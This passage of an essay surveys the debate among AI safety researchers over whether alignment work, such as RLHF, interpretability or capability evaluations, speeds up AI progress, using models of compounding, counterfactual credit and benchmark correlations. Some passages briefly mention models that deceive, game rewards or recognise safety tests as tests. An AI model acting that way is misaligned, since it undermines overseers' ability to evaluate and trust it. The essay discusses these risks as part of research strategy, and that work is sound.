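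In the discussion under its essay, Conjecture also argued that today's kind of AI was a historical accident. If GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not drawn everyone's attention to scaling, the field could have pursued symbolic methods, or used small neural networks to solve separate parts of a problem. If so, the people who set that direction made an enormous difference. This is a reason for caution about the rare piece of work that might open a new direction, but it has little bearing on one more improvement within an existing one. Christiano observed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that alignment researchers didn't open the current direction. Mainstream language researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and Alec Radford at OpenAI introduced generative pre-training for reasons unrelated to alignment.

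### Do small early gains compound?

Conjecture's essay illustrates the danger with a graph of two exponential curves. One gets a small early boost, pulls steadily further ahead, and reaches the level of the first "lethal" AI much sooner.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that the boost in the graph wasn't small, because it equalled the progress the whole field would otherwise make in a third to a half of the time left before the catastrophe. He thought that to have that much effect, a researcher would need something like a way to get GPT-3's performance from GPT-2's computing power. Another reader compared the curves and found that the boost doubled capability in one go.

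Shah ignored compounding and asked only how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain.

Suppose that capability doubles every 12 months and that AI becomes dangerous at 1,024 times its present level, which is ten years away. Someone then finds a technique that raises capability by 10% overnight. The field would have needed

12 × log₂(1.1) ≈ 1.65 months

to grow by 10%, so dangerous AI arrives 1.65 months sooner. If today's level is 1, the gap between the two curves starts at 0.1 and grows to about 93 by the time the higher curve reaches the dangerous level. This widening gap is what makes the graph look alarming. But the lower curve is also rising much faster by then, and it still needs only 1.65 months to catch up. If the technique arrives in the ninth year instead of today, it saves the same 1.65 months.

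The same reasoning works for any pattern of growth in which the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. Call that speed *f*(*x*) when capability is at level *x*. The time left until dangerous AI is

*T* = ∫ d*x* / *f*(*x*),

where the integral runs from the present level to the dangerous one. In other words, *T* adds up the time the field spends on each small step. A sudden gain skips some steps and leaves the time needed for all the others unchanged, so it saves exactly the time that the field would have spent on the steps it skipped.

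How long those steps would have taken depends on the pattern of growth. The table shows how much time a 10% jump saves in three made-up cases, each starting with a doubling time of about 12 months.

| Pattern of growth | Early jump | Late jump |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.65 months | 1.65 months |
| Each doubling takes half as long as the one before | 2.2 months | 8 days, after three doublings |
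| S-curve, which flattens towards a ceiling | 1.7 months | 10.5 months, at 80% of the ceiling |

When growth is faster than exponential, an early gain does save more time than a late one. This may sound like Conjecture's claim, but the reason is different. The field moves slowly early on, so it would have taken longer to make the same gain. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines how AI systems might produce such growth by improving AI software ever faster on a fixed amount of hardware. Shah's method still works in that case if the speed of the feedback depends only on how capable the systems are. An S-curve, which Conjecture's essay says progress often follows, is worse for its argument, because late gains save far more time than early ones once the curve begins to flatten.

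Conjecture answered that the graph was a quick copy of a whiteboard sketch, meant only to remind people that effects compound. As another example, it said that if a discovery attracts $2 billion of extra investment today, and that investment grows at 20% a year, it adds far more than $2 billion after ten years. If the same discovery were made later, the investment would have less time to grow. Shah asked why anyone would measure the effect in dollars, and why the later discovery would still be worth only $2 billion.

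His questions show the mistake. Suppose total investment today is $100 billion and the discovery adds $2 billion, or 2%. After ten years of 20% annual growth, the total is about $619 billion and the extra money has grown to $12.4 billion, which is still 2%. A discovery that adds 2% ten years from now also adds $12.4 billion. Whenever the discovery happens, investment reaches each later level about 40 days sooner.

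### When a gain changes the pace

Shah's method fails if a gain also speeds up later progress, for example by attracting people, competitors or money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The speed of progress then depends on more than the level of capabilities reached.

Suppose again that dangerous AI is ten years away and capability doubles every 12 months. If the 10% jump impresses investors enough to make all later progress 1% faster, dangerous AI arrives 2.8 months sooner instead of 1.65 months. If it makes later progress 5% faster, dangerous AI arrives 7.3 months sooner, and most of the lost time comes from the faster pace.

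Early capability gains can do more damage than late ones, as Conjecture fears, because the money and people they attract have longer to make a difference. A 1% faster pace shortens the time left by about 1.2 months if there are ten years left, but by less than four days if there is one. Conjecture made a much better argument than the graph when it told Christiano that more impressive models bring attention and investment, and that the earlier the money arrives, the sooner its effects follow.

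The damage then depends on how long investors would otherwise have taken to notice. If something else would have impressed them just as much two years later, the faster pace matters for only two years and saves about a week. If GPT-4 would have changed people's expectations even without ChatGPT, as Christiano thought, much of the money would have arrived only a few months later.

### What if everyone reasons this way?

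Conjecture calls it "dangerous decision theory" for individual alignment researchers to dismiss their contributions to capabilities as small, because the contributions of all alignment researchers would quickly add up.

In a comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, Christiano roughly estimated how much safety researchers add to capabilities progress. He guessed that between 1% and 10% of AI researchers work on existential safety. He also guessed that safety researchers who ignore side effects when choosing projects speed up capabilities about a tenth as much as they would by working on capabilities directly. If progress is proportional to effort, they would then contribute between 0.1% and 1% of it, or nine hours to four days of progress a year.

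He thought the most interesting disagreement was over the "tenth". Other people in AI safety seemed to think that safety researchers add about as much to capabilities as capabilities researchers do, and that good alignment work adds about ten times as much. The tenfold figure can't be right for safety researchers in general. If they made up 10% of the field and each contributed ten times as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher, they would account for as much progress as the entire field would make if everyone worked on capabilities. The figure could still be right for a few exceptional people, most obviously the inventors of RLHF.

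Part of Conjecture's objection is logical and doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose three safety teams are about to find, within a month of each other, the same technique, which would speed AI up by 12 days. Each can truthfully say it makes almost no difference, because if it stopped, another team would publish within weeks. But if all three stopped and nobody else was looking, the field would go without the technique. Together, then, the teams speed AI up by 12 days, even though their separate effects add up to almost nothing.

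Each of the three teams can be right that someone else would have done its work, even if nobody would have done it had all three held back. Researchers choosing a rule for their whole community should therefore ask what would happen if everyone in it held back. Holding back would still achieve little if companies would soon find the technique anyway, but Conjecture's objection is strong if only safety researchers are working on the problem.

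### Can the effects add up to too much?

Christiano accused his critics of overestimating, saying that the effects they claimed added up to far more than the variation in AI investment. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he listed nine causes besides ChatGPT, including the existence of OpenAI, Microsoft's willingness to invest in it, the surprising effectiveness of transformers, and the revenue companies were already earning from language models.

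The reply was that the variances of independent effects add up, but their typical sizes don't. Suppose ChatGPT and the nine others are independent, and each typically moves investment up or down by $10 billion. Together they typically move it by √10 × $10 billion, or about $32 billion, because increases and decreases partly cancel. That is well below the $50 billion to $125 billion of variation that Habryka was trying to explain.

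But the reply relies on some of the causes pushing investment *down*. If all ten raised it by $10 billion in the same year, and their effects simply added, investment would be $100 billion higher than usual unless something else held it back. The items on Christiano's list also aren't independent, since Microsoft couldn't have invested in OpenAI if OpenAI hadn't existed.

When contributions depend on each other in this way, their individual effects can correctly add up to more than the total effect, as with the two founders who each get credit for their whole company. If three teams each make an essential part of a product that brings dangerous AI forward by 30 days, each team's counterfactual effect is 30 days. These effects add up to 90 days, although the product sped up AI by only 30.

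Each team's arithmetic is correct, but a counterfactual effect is different from a share of the credit. Dividing the credit equally gives each team ten days. That may be fair in a history, but it would mislead a team deciding whether to go ahead, because its decision determines all 30 days.

Researchers' individual effects on capabilities add up to more than their combined effect when they need each other's work, and to less when they could replace each other. So a sum that looks too large or too small doesn't prove that any of them misjudged their own effect.

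### Do researchers have reasons to guess low?

Investors, journals and the press reward progress in capabilities much more than progress in alignment, so Conjecture expects people to be quicker to find justifications for advancing capabilities than objections to it. A comment on *A note about differential technological development* explains why these incentives might bias even an honest researcher. Most of the ways a piece of work might help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can argue for almost any conclusion about its overall effect, and they will prefer the conclusion that their own work does good.

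Shah disagreed about where the pressure lies. Society at large rewards capabilities, but he thought hardly any effort had gone into persuading *alignment researchers* to advance them. The only examples he could name were a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one short post, whereas people had written at length about slowing AI down. He added that "others would do it anyway" is only a reason to think that advancing capabilities does little harm, not a reason to do it.

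His experience of incentives at DeepMind, and before that at CHAI, an academic centre for AI safety, also differed from Conjecture's. The main influences on him were social pressure to work on safety rather than capabilities and the wish to do something meaningful. He also used to feel uncomfortable that he might be contributing to a problem that could end humanity. Another participant in the discussion did feel tempted by wishful thinking, and needed a lot of willpower to resist it.

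*In favor of accelerating problems you’re trying to solve*, a direct reply published two months after Conjecture's essay, cites John von Neumann's work on early nuclear weapons as an example of acceleration that led to stability. It received a score of 2 on LessWrong, which may reflect the quality of the argument but hardly suggests that the forum rewards people for defending acceleration.

Conjecture replied that many alignment researchers work for companies that build advanced AI, and that they care about their status in the wider world like everyone else. Shah accepted only that researchers in communities where capabilities work has high status should worry about bias. This narrower claim is more useful because it identifies who should be most careful. A safety researcher whose employer sells the resulting model has a much stronger incentive to underestimate what their work adds to capabilities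 than a university researcher whose colleagues disapprove of capabilities research.

In 2026 a critic of plans to speed up safety-relevant abilities described an inconsistency that is easier to check than anyone's motives. When some researchers explain the benefits of improving models at, say, messy conceptual reasoning, they call the problem tractable and point out that AI companies neglect it. When asked whether this will speed up AI, they reply that companies have invested billions and have already found all the easy improvements. The critic admitted to hearing the second argument only rarely, but thought it hard to believe all of the following at once:

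- the research is very tractable
- it overlaps with capabilities research
- nobody can find easy improvements in capabilities any more.

A researcher might claim, without contradiction, that a technique improves philosophical reasoning and hardly anything else. But the overlap between philosophical reasoning and general capabilities has to be very small for the side effect to be negligible. If a technique advances philosophical reasoning by a year and general capabilities by 5% as much, it still moves general capabilities ahead by about 18 days.

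The same check applies to claims that others would soon have found a technique. If so, the benefit of finding it first is limited as well as the harm, as with RLHF. Anyone who counts the benefit as permanent and the harm as temporary needs to explain the difference.

### How high should the bar be?

Conjecture compares advancing capabilities with stealing. Most people accept that theft is occasionally necessary, but they demand much stronger evidence than usual before believing that a particular theft is. Shah wanted critics to argue that closing overhangs usually does harm, instead of asserting it and moving on to the burden of proof. Christiano asked them to make their case "rather than restating the conclusion louder and with stronger moral language".

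There is a better argument for a high bar, which starts from Conjecture's point that one group can act alone. Suppose ten groups are each considering a capabilities project that would do harm overall, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Although each group is right nine times out of ten, the project probably goes ahead. If every group required enough evidence to cut its chance of error to 1%, the chance that any of them goes ahead would fall to about 10%. Requiring stronger evidence therefore makes sense even if no group is biased.

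The calculation probably overestimates the problem, because groups that read the same essays and talk to the same people tend to make the same mistakes. A higher bar also stops some projects that would have done good, and it makes little difference if companies with no interest in the argument would do the same work within months.

Conjecture replied to Christiano that it was most concerned about people who deliberately speed up capabilities and justify this as helpful for alignment. It worried less about side effects, though they were the reason it had a policy on sharing hazardous information. It agreed with much of what he had said about the value of later time, but thought faster progress became harmful at GPT-2 rather than GPT-3. For deliberate acceleration, even a small allowance for bias matters. Acceleration exactly breaks even under Christiano's central guesses, so reducing *r* from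 0.5 to 0.4 turns ten days of it into a net loss of two present days. A project with large direct benefits for safety could easily make up for that loss, but not one whose main benefit is the acceleration itself.

### Which way do the errors run?

Researchers probably *overestimate* the direct effect of an ordinary technique. They tend to report the tests on which it works best, and its gains overlap with those of other techniques. How long the effect lasts is harder to judge. The unpublished check by AI Impacts found no slowdown after large advances, which is weak evidence that acceleration lasts longer than Christiano thinks. Someone could measure part of this by checking how often an independent group later published the same technique, and how much later.

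Researchers' serious underestimates are probably about the money, people and competitors their work attracts, which depend on other people's decisions, often years later. When Christiano was training simulated robots from human feedback in 2017, he couldn't have known how the public would react to ChatGPT. Even Habryka, who already thought ChatGPT's impact was huge, raised his estimate of it by half within weeks.

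These effects are also very unevenly distributed. If 99 techniques out of a hundred have no lasting effect and one brings dangerous AI forward by 30 days, the average technique brings it forward by about seven hours. A researcher who guesses "almost nothing" for each will be right 99 times, but nearly all the harm will come from the one time the guess is wrong. Work that could become a popular product or a striking public demonstration therefore deserves much more scrutiny than a technique that only other specialists will notice.

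## Should researchers avoid alignment work that also improves capabilities?

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside proposed that safety researchers look for work that makes AI safer without making it more generally capable, and that they measure both effects instead of relying on intuition. Christiano thinks a rule like this would exclude a lot of useful safety work while delaying capabilities progress very little.

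### Safer than the trend

Hendrycks and Woodside illustrated the rule with image classifiers. One safety skill is anomaly detection, noticing when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Classifiers that label ordinary photographs more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher can improve anomaly detection just by building a better classifier. The rule excludes this because general progress would bring the same gain anyway. The gain is also limited. If the trend continued, even a classifier that never mislabelled a photograph would score only about 88% on anomaly detection, where guessing scores 50% and perfect detection scores 100%. A higher score would require a method that detects anomalies better than the classifier's accuracy would predict.

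Christiano, like Hendrycks, wants more safety at each level of capability, but they disagree about what to do with work that improves both safety and capabilities. Christiano rejects the argument that smarter models are safer because they better understand what people want. He accepts that smarter models make fewer accidental errors, and that faster progress helps in that respect, but he doesn't think such errors are a big part of the potential harm. He worries mainly about AI systems that try to cause harm. That risk depends on how safe a system is at a given level of capability, and reaching that level sooner doesn't reduce it.

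Hendrycks would avoid almost all alignment work that also improves capabilities. He accepts that the goal is a better balance between safety and capabilities, but he doesn't trust researchers to judge that balance project by project, because they are uncertain about the effects, compete with each other, and have strong incentives to rationalize making models more capable. A rule that safety research must have minimal effects on capabilities is easier to check, which matters more as the field grows. He and Woodside allowed that improving capabilities might be acceptable if safety research ever became impossible without it, but they counted more than a dozen lines of research that could avoid it.

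Hendrycks also gives a reason to avoid such work that applies even if acceleration does no harm. Suppose that work on adversarial robustness, which protects models against inputs designed to fool them, turned out to be the best way to raise accuracy on ordinary photographs. Many capabilities researchers would then take it up, and safety researchers would be more useful elsewhere.

### What counts as a general capability?

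Hendrycks uses "general capabilities" to mean broadly useful abilities such as prediction, reasoning, planning and efficient learning, not everything that makes a product worth more. A model that resists attacks, for example, may sell better without being more intelligent. He grants that companies are more likely to deploy systems that seem safe, and that this could bring danger sooner, but he considers the effect very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. He also thinks that objecting to every such effect would rule out too much, since even warning people about AI may attract investors.

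To keep side effects small, he divides broad safety goals into parts. Truthfulness, for example, combines three things. Suppose someone asks a model when a bridge opened. The model is accurate if it believes the right year. It is calibrated if it's right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. It is honest if it reports the year that it actually believes. Accuracy is plainly a general capability, so Hendrycks recommends working on the other two. Hendrycks makes similar divisions elsewhere:

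| Goal | Work with small side effects | Work with larger side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Getting a model to report what it believes | Giving it more accurate beliefs |
| Human values | Teaching it about lasting values such as wellbeing and impartiality | Training it on which summaries or answers people prefer |
| Cooperation | Giving it a disposition to help others | Making it better at games that reward cooperation |
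| Moral philosophy | Applying the research ability that models already have | Improving their research ability in general |

People prefer smarter models, so training a model towards the answers people like also trains it to be more capable. This counts against RLHF.

Christiano doubted that the research in the safer column is as safe as it looks. Unreliability keeps companies from using AI in many applications, so robustness research that works on real products makes them more valuable. He disagreed even more strongly about honesty, because confident false statements were a major obstacle to releasing products, especially for a company like Google. Hendrycks's division only partly answers this objection, because a model that admits when it is unsure is much easier to sell, even though it is only better calibrated, not more accurate.

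Honesty research can also close a capability overhang. If a model has learned more than its answers reveal, a method that detects when it is lying might bring out the hidden knowledge. Hendrycks acknowledges this and suggests studying how a model represents truth in general, without questioning it about particular facts.

They also disagreed about interpretability. Christiano thought its effects on capabilities were often far from zero, particularly when it reveals what a model is really doing. Hendrycks replied that he couldn't name any leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability research. Another participant feared that it would help people design better models, and linked to a recent design as a possible example. The evidence at the time favored Hendrycks, but interpretability had not yet had much success, and more successful research would presumably be more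 useful to everybody, including capabilities researchers.

Hendrycks's main example shows a more basic problem with the distinction between capability and commercial value. He blamed InstructGPT for making ChatGPT arrive far earlier, which made Google more competitive and sent many billions of dollars into AI. This harm came through commercial value. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, so a researcher who had checked only those tests would have approved it. Hendrycks can reply that his list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and following clear instructions. That would rule out RLHF, but it would also bring back much of the commercial value he meant to leave out.

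### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Hendrycks later helped test how far safety and capability can be separated. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether well-known safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. The title is their term for presenting an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety.

They first needed a single measure of capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, including school mathematics and medical exam questions, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. If *B*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled result on test *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that test, the model's capabilities score is

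*s*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ.

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, zero means no relationship, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to be less safe. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

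| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
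| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The benchmarks in the top half of the table justify the suspicion behind the rule. A company could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. Google DeepMind has reported results on part of a bias benchmark called BBQ as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators included that part only for comparison. That part has a correlation of 76.8%, compared with −37.3% for the part that does test for bias.

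Intuition poorly predicted which benchmarks would track capability. ETHICS, which Hendrycks helped to create, was meant to measure something quite different from intelligence, but its scores tracked capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of what a model knows about ethics track capability while tests of how it behaves do not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation. The correlation can also depend on the formula used. On a test of general knowledge, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had only a 20.1% correlation.

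The high correlations are fairly secure, but the low ones are uncertain. With only 26 models in the sample, the true correlation for Discrim-Eval could plausibly be anywhere from about −10% to 65%. The uncertainty is even greater because several of the models came from the same families. The models are also old, including Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are far weaker than today's best systems. Stronger models might rank differently.

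A more important limitation is that the correlations indicate how much a safety score rises when capabilities improve, while a safety researcher wants to know how much capabilities will improve if the safety work succeeds. Hendrycks had treated these as separate questions for each area of research, and they can have different answers. For example, more capable models score better on ETHICS, but teaching a model more about ethics needn't make it better at mathematics.

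The same limitation weakens Ren and colleagues' conclusion about scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. They point out that researchers often test oversight methods, such as debate, on GPQA and QuALITY, which closely track capability, and argue that much of this work amounts to general capabilities research. This is a fair complaint if a method's only success is a higher score. But a debate experiment can use the same questions to test whether a judge who doesn't know the answers makes better decisions after hearing two models argue. The benchmarks' correlation with capability doesn't show whether debate helps the judge in this way.

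A direct test of the rule would compare the same model before and after the safety method is applied. The August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers did something close to this when it checked for damage to general abilities. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten methods that failed, so these methods reduced capabilities, at least on that test.

### What would the rule save?

Christiano's main objection is about quantities. Hendrycks's aim of improving the ratio of safety to capabilities leads to strange choices, because a project that adds one unit of safety and nothing to capabilities has an infinitely good ratio. Christiano would rather have ten units of safety and one of capabilities, if each unit takes about the same amount of work. He would judge a project by

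safety progress − *X* × acceleration,

where *X* is how much safety progress it would take to make up for one unit of acceleration. The larger project is then better whenever 10 − *X* is greater than 1, so *X* would have to reach 9 before the small, clean project was as good. He complained that he hadn't seen anyone concerned about side effects offer a reasonable calculation of this kind.

In the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, he roughly estimated how the harm safety researchers do by speeding up AI compares with the good they do by making it safer. The estimate uses three numbers. *A* is safety researchers' share of the field (he used 1% to 10%), *B* is their effect on capabilities relative to that of capabilities researchers (he used a tenth), and *C* is how bad a month of acceleration is compared with how good a month of safety progress is (he used 10).

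In a month, safety researchers speed AI up by *A* × *B* months. Each month of acceleration cancels the value of *C* months of safety progress, so the harm as a share of the benefit is

*A* × *B* × *C*.

The top row of the table uses Christiano's own guess for *B*, and *C* is 10 throughout.

| *B* | Harm if *A* = 1% | Harm if *A* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% of the benefit | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
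| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

Much of the disagreement is about *B*. *A* is basically a head count, and someone who accepts Christiano's values for *A* and *C* can still reach almost any conclusion by changing *B*. If *B* is 0.1, avoiding every side effect would save at most a tenth of the value of safety research. If it is 1, as Christiano thought others in AI safety assumed, side effects might cancel all of that value, and the rule looks sensible. If it is 10, the average safety researcher at best does as much good as harm, and may do ten times as much harm as good.

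The other two numbers may need adjusting. Christiano also guessed that adding 10% more people to capabilities work would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and progress depends heavily on computing power. If the same applies to side effects, the figures in the top row fall by about two thirds. *C* should also allow for slower progress later. If it doesn't already, a clawback of 0.5 and a *k* of 1.5 would reduce it from 10 to 2.5. *C* presumably also falls as *A* rises, since a month of safety progress is worth more when ten times as many people contribute to it. The right-hand column therefore probably overstates the harm.

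*B* also varies widely between projects, which an average doesn't show. Suppose that 99 safety projects out of 100 have a *B* of 0.05 and the last, a future equivalent of RLHF, has a *B* of 5. The average is still about 0.1, but half of all the acceleration comes from one project. Stopping that project would halve the acceleration and barely slow safety research, unless it was also one of the most useful. Stopping the other 99 too would prevent much less acceleration per project.

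Christiano thought that a rule excluding 30% of research topics would reduce the field's output by more than 30%. This isn't obvious, because researchers can move to other topics, but it is plausible if the excluded topics are unusually productive or if other topics depend on them. He gives some reason to think so by arguing that machine learning advances largely by solving problems that already exist. Researchers get quick feedback on such problems, and companies will pay to have them solved, so the rule would tend to exclude work where progress is easiest to see. Even if the loss were much smaller, the rule might not be worth having. For example, it wouldn't be if it reduced the field's output by 15% and the harm it avoided were only as bad as losing 10% or less.

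He also thought that holding back would leave the gains for others to take later. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that avoiding RLHF "at best introduces an important overhang". One reader replied that it would be better still if everyone then agreed not to rush ahead. That's true, but a rule that only safety researchers follow wouldn't stop companies from rushing ahead.

### When alignment improves the product

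An alignment tax is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Some alignment methods have a *negative* tax, meaning that they make the system better at what its users want, and this gain outweighs what the developer gives up. RLHF is the standard example, since people preferred a small model trained with it to one more than a hundred times larger trained without it.

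Companies are much more likely to use a method with a negative alignment tax, meaning one that also makes models more capable. Research on power-averseness aims to build models that avoid acquiring more power than a task needs. Hendrycks expects this work, by contrast, to reduce general capabilities by default, because it limits what a model can do. That would avoid the side effect of advancing capabilities, but he concedes that the models would be less valuable, and he asks what military would want them. He and Woodside therefore don't recommend reducing capabilities on purpose. Under their rule, the ideal method makes a model safer and changes nothing else.

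Suppose that two methods each reduce the risk from an AI system by 10%. The first makes models slightly worse, and the developers of one system in five use it. The second makes models better, and everyone uses it. If all the systems are equally dangerous, the first method reduces the total risk by 2% and the second by 10%. The second is the better choice if speeding up AI development adds less risk than the extra 8% this method removes. But companies also have more reason to discover the second method on their own, so safety researchers who work on it may only make both the benefit and the harm arrive sooner.

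Safety research can also speed up deployment without improving a model's abilities. Suppose a company will release a system only if it believes the chance of a disaster is below 5%. The chance is now 8%, so the company waits. Safety researchers reduce it to 4%, the company releases the system, and the world faces a 4% risk that it would have avoided for as long as the company waited. The company's limit is probably too high, because most of a disaster's victims would be outside the company. But if a competitor would have released a similar system at 8% anyway, the same research halves the risk.

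The answer depends largely on whether the failures that researchers fix resemble the ones that could be catastrophic. If AI failures range smoothly from minor to disastrous, fixing the common ones probably reduces the worst ones too. But if a system can behave well and then suddenly fail catastrophically, fixing minor failures may mostly remove the warnings that would have held companies back.

OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026, which it used to repair flaws in its restricted environments, shows why the rule needs exceptions. If the pause really depended on these repairs, every hour the security staff saved let frontier training resume an hour sooner. By that measure, their work had an enormous side effect on capabilities, yet nobody would want them to leave the flaws in place to prolong the pause.

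### Doing, delaying and publishing

Christiano distinguishes between avoiding a line of work indefinitely and waiting until it is useful. If nobody in safety ever does work with side effects, many areas will never get even the easy safety improvements. But some research only becomes useful with stronger models, and researchers can still make the easy discoveries once those models exist. He thinks researchers systematically overvalue making such discoveries first. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he called this the most compelling argument that his own work had little impact, since most of the methods that built on RLHF didn't work well until after GPT-3.

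Waiting has a drawback when a method needs long testing. Hendrycks and Woodside gave an example from mathematics. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the mistake in it for eleven years. A safety method that researchers first try a few months before it has to work may also contain mistakes that nobody has found yet. So waiting makes most sense for work that researchers can check quickly once suitable models exist.

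A researcher who goes ahead still has to decide what to publish. Keeping an alignment method secret prevents most of the capability gains it would cause, but it also prevents most of the safety benefit, because the companies that build the most capable systems need to use it. Sharing it only with those companies still gives it to the people who can use it to advance the frontier. Secrecy works better when a project's safety results can be published without its capability results. For example, researchers who find that a common training method makes models deceptive could publish the finding and the test for it, but leave out a trick they developed along the way for training models more cheaply.

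Researchers can compromise by publishing later. If others would have found the method in six months, waiting that long removes its direct effect on capabilities. It also removes the head start for safety, but that may not matter if the method only becomes useful with much more dangerous systems. Meanwhile, the researchers could let a few trusted people check the work for mistakes. But if the method would reduce harm from today's models, waiting means six months of harm that it could have reduced.

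Christiano thought critics should worry more about publicity than about research that makes products workable. According to him, Anthropic trained a conversational agent very similar to ChatGPT long before ChatGPT came out, and used it for research without attracting attention, even though it believed a demonstration would help it raise money. OpenAI's free, open release created the excitement. The order of events supports him, because OpenAI had published the InstructGPT method months earlier with far less effect on investors. But Anthropic's restraint also shows that one company can achieve little by keeping quiet, since a competitor released much the same thing anyway.

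These decisions shouldn't rest with the researcher alone. Christiano accepts that people are likely to underestimate the risks of their own work, partly because they are attached to it and partly because the people who worry least about a project are the most likely to take it on, so he thinks outside oversight is reasonable. Review is most useful before publication, because researchers can't take back a method once other people have read it.

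## Should abilities useful for safety be brought out early?

In 2023, Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argued that researchers should publish much more about what models can do, even though nobody can take that information back once others have read it. He wrote it at the request of ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. He wanted the team to share its test tasks, its results and its impressions of what agents did well and badly. He would also have included small improvements in agent design when the team couldn't easily separate them from the results.

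Other researchers have since gone further and proposed improving the skills that safety research needs, such as philosophical reasoning, sooner than the skills that make AI dangerous.

### Publishing what models can do

Christiano thought most of the risk over the next few years came from AI taking people by surprise. A company decides how carefully to guard a model by estimating how much harm a thief could do with it, so a low estimate leads to weak security. Even a cautious company might, for example, trust a safety test because it wrongly believes that the model can't tell a test from real use.

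Christiano guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing the information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the resulting acceleration. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10%, and better information cuts it by a fifth, to 8%. At that ratio, the acceleration would add back 0.2 to 0.4 of a percentage point.

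Apart from the clawback, he had several reasons for thinking the downside was small. People who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so published tests mostly inform everyone else. Those most eager to scale up were already short of chips, money and trained staff, so more enthusiasm would add little. He also thought recent progress had come mainly from scale and efficiency, and little from detailed knowledge of what models could and couldn't do.

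OpenAI's July 2026 article about the two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 told outsiders about features that OpenAI's own products already used. But outsiders include investors and rival companies, and ChatGPT sped up AI far more by impressing them than by teaching researchers anything.

The benefit-to-cost ratio of between 5 and 10 leaves some room for error, but not much. If the benefits are half as large as Christiano thought and the costs three times as large, publishing is still worthwhile at an estimated ratio of 10 but not at 5. He granted that the benefit is hard to quantify because it is hard to measure how much better people understand AI.

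A team can also choose what to reveal. When ARC Evals published its work on GPT-4 and Claude, it left out transcripts and the details of its agents. Christiano thought this was too cautious. One reader worried that companies would compete for the best score, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all the models. The team had published the number of agents that completed each task, which also makes companies harder to compare.

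Another reader thought the decision should depend mainly on what people would try anyway, and gave the example of ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody had told to destroy humanity. If users are going to build such agents as soon as a model comes out, it makes sense for testers to try a careful version first. It is harder to defend building a much better one than any user would have attempted.

Secrecy also hurts safety researchers. One of them recalled that a few people had expected autonomous agents in 2023, but that many others who worried about alignment were surprised. Capabilities researchers had meanwhile been discussing the subject openly.

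### Are agents a safer kind of AI?

Christiano was especially willing to share information about agents because he thought they were safer than larger models. An agent like AutoGPT, an early example, pursues a goal through a series of written steps. At each step the language model predicts what a sensible person would do, so it would avoid a sub-plan that people would find unacceptable. The agent doesn't need a measurable target that it could learn to game. Christiano therefore thought agents might become as useful as people before reward hacking became a serious problem.

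He also thought that better agent design could substitute for a larger model. If a small model with good scaffolding can do the same work as a large one without it, the small one is easier to oversee and less likely to be deceptive. This claim is about safety at a given level of capability, so it could be true even if improving agents brings that level sooner.

Habryka, who had argued with Christiano about RLHF a few months earlier, expected agents to develop differently. He thought the fastest way to build a good one was end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing whole tasks and let it work out how to do them. He considered this "among the worst ways AI could develop" for anyone trying to align it. He said he knew of no fair example in which splitting a task into parts worked better than a good prompt.

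Somebody gave the example of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code. Its developers had removed parts of its scaffolding one at a time and found that the parts mattered. Habryka accepted the example, but guessed that if OpenAI wanted to solve the problem, it would mostly use reinforcement learning, with much simpler scaffolding.

Christiano offered to bet on several predictions. He expected a growing gap between the answers models give immediately and the ones they reach by reasoning in steps or using tools. He gave a 50% chance that dividing a task among copies of a model that each see only part of the task would help about as much as step-by-step reasoning had. He thought end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences", and that models trained this way would still reason in steps that at least looked comprehensible.

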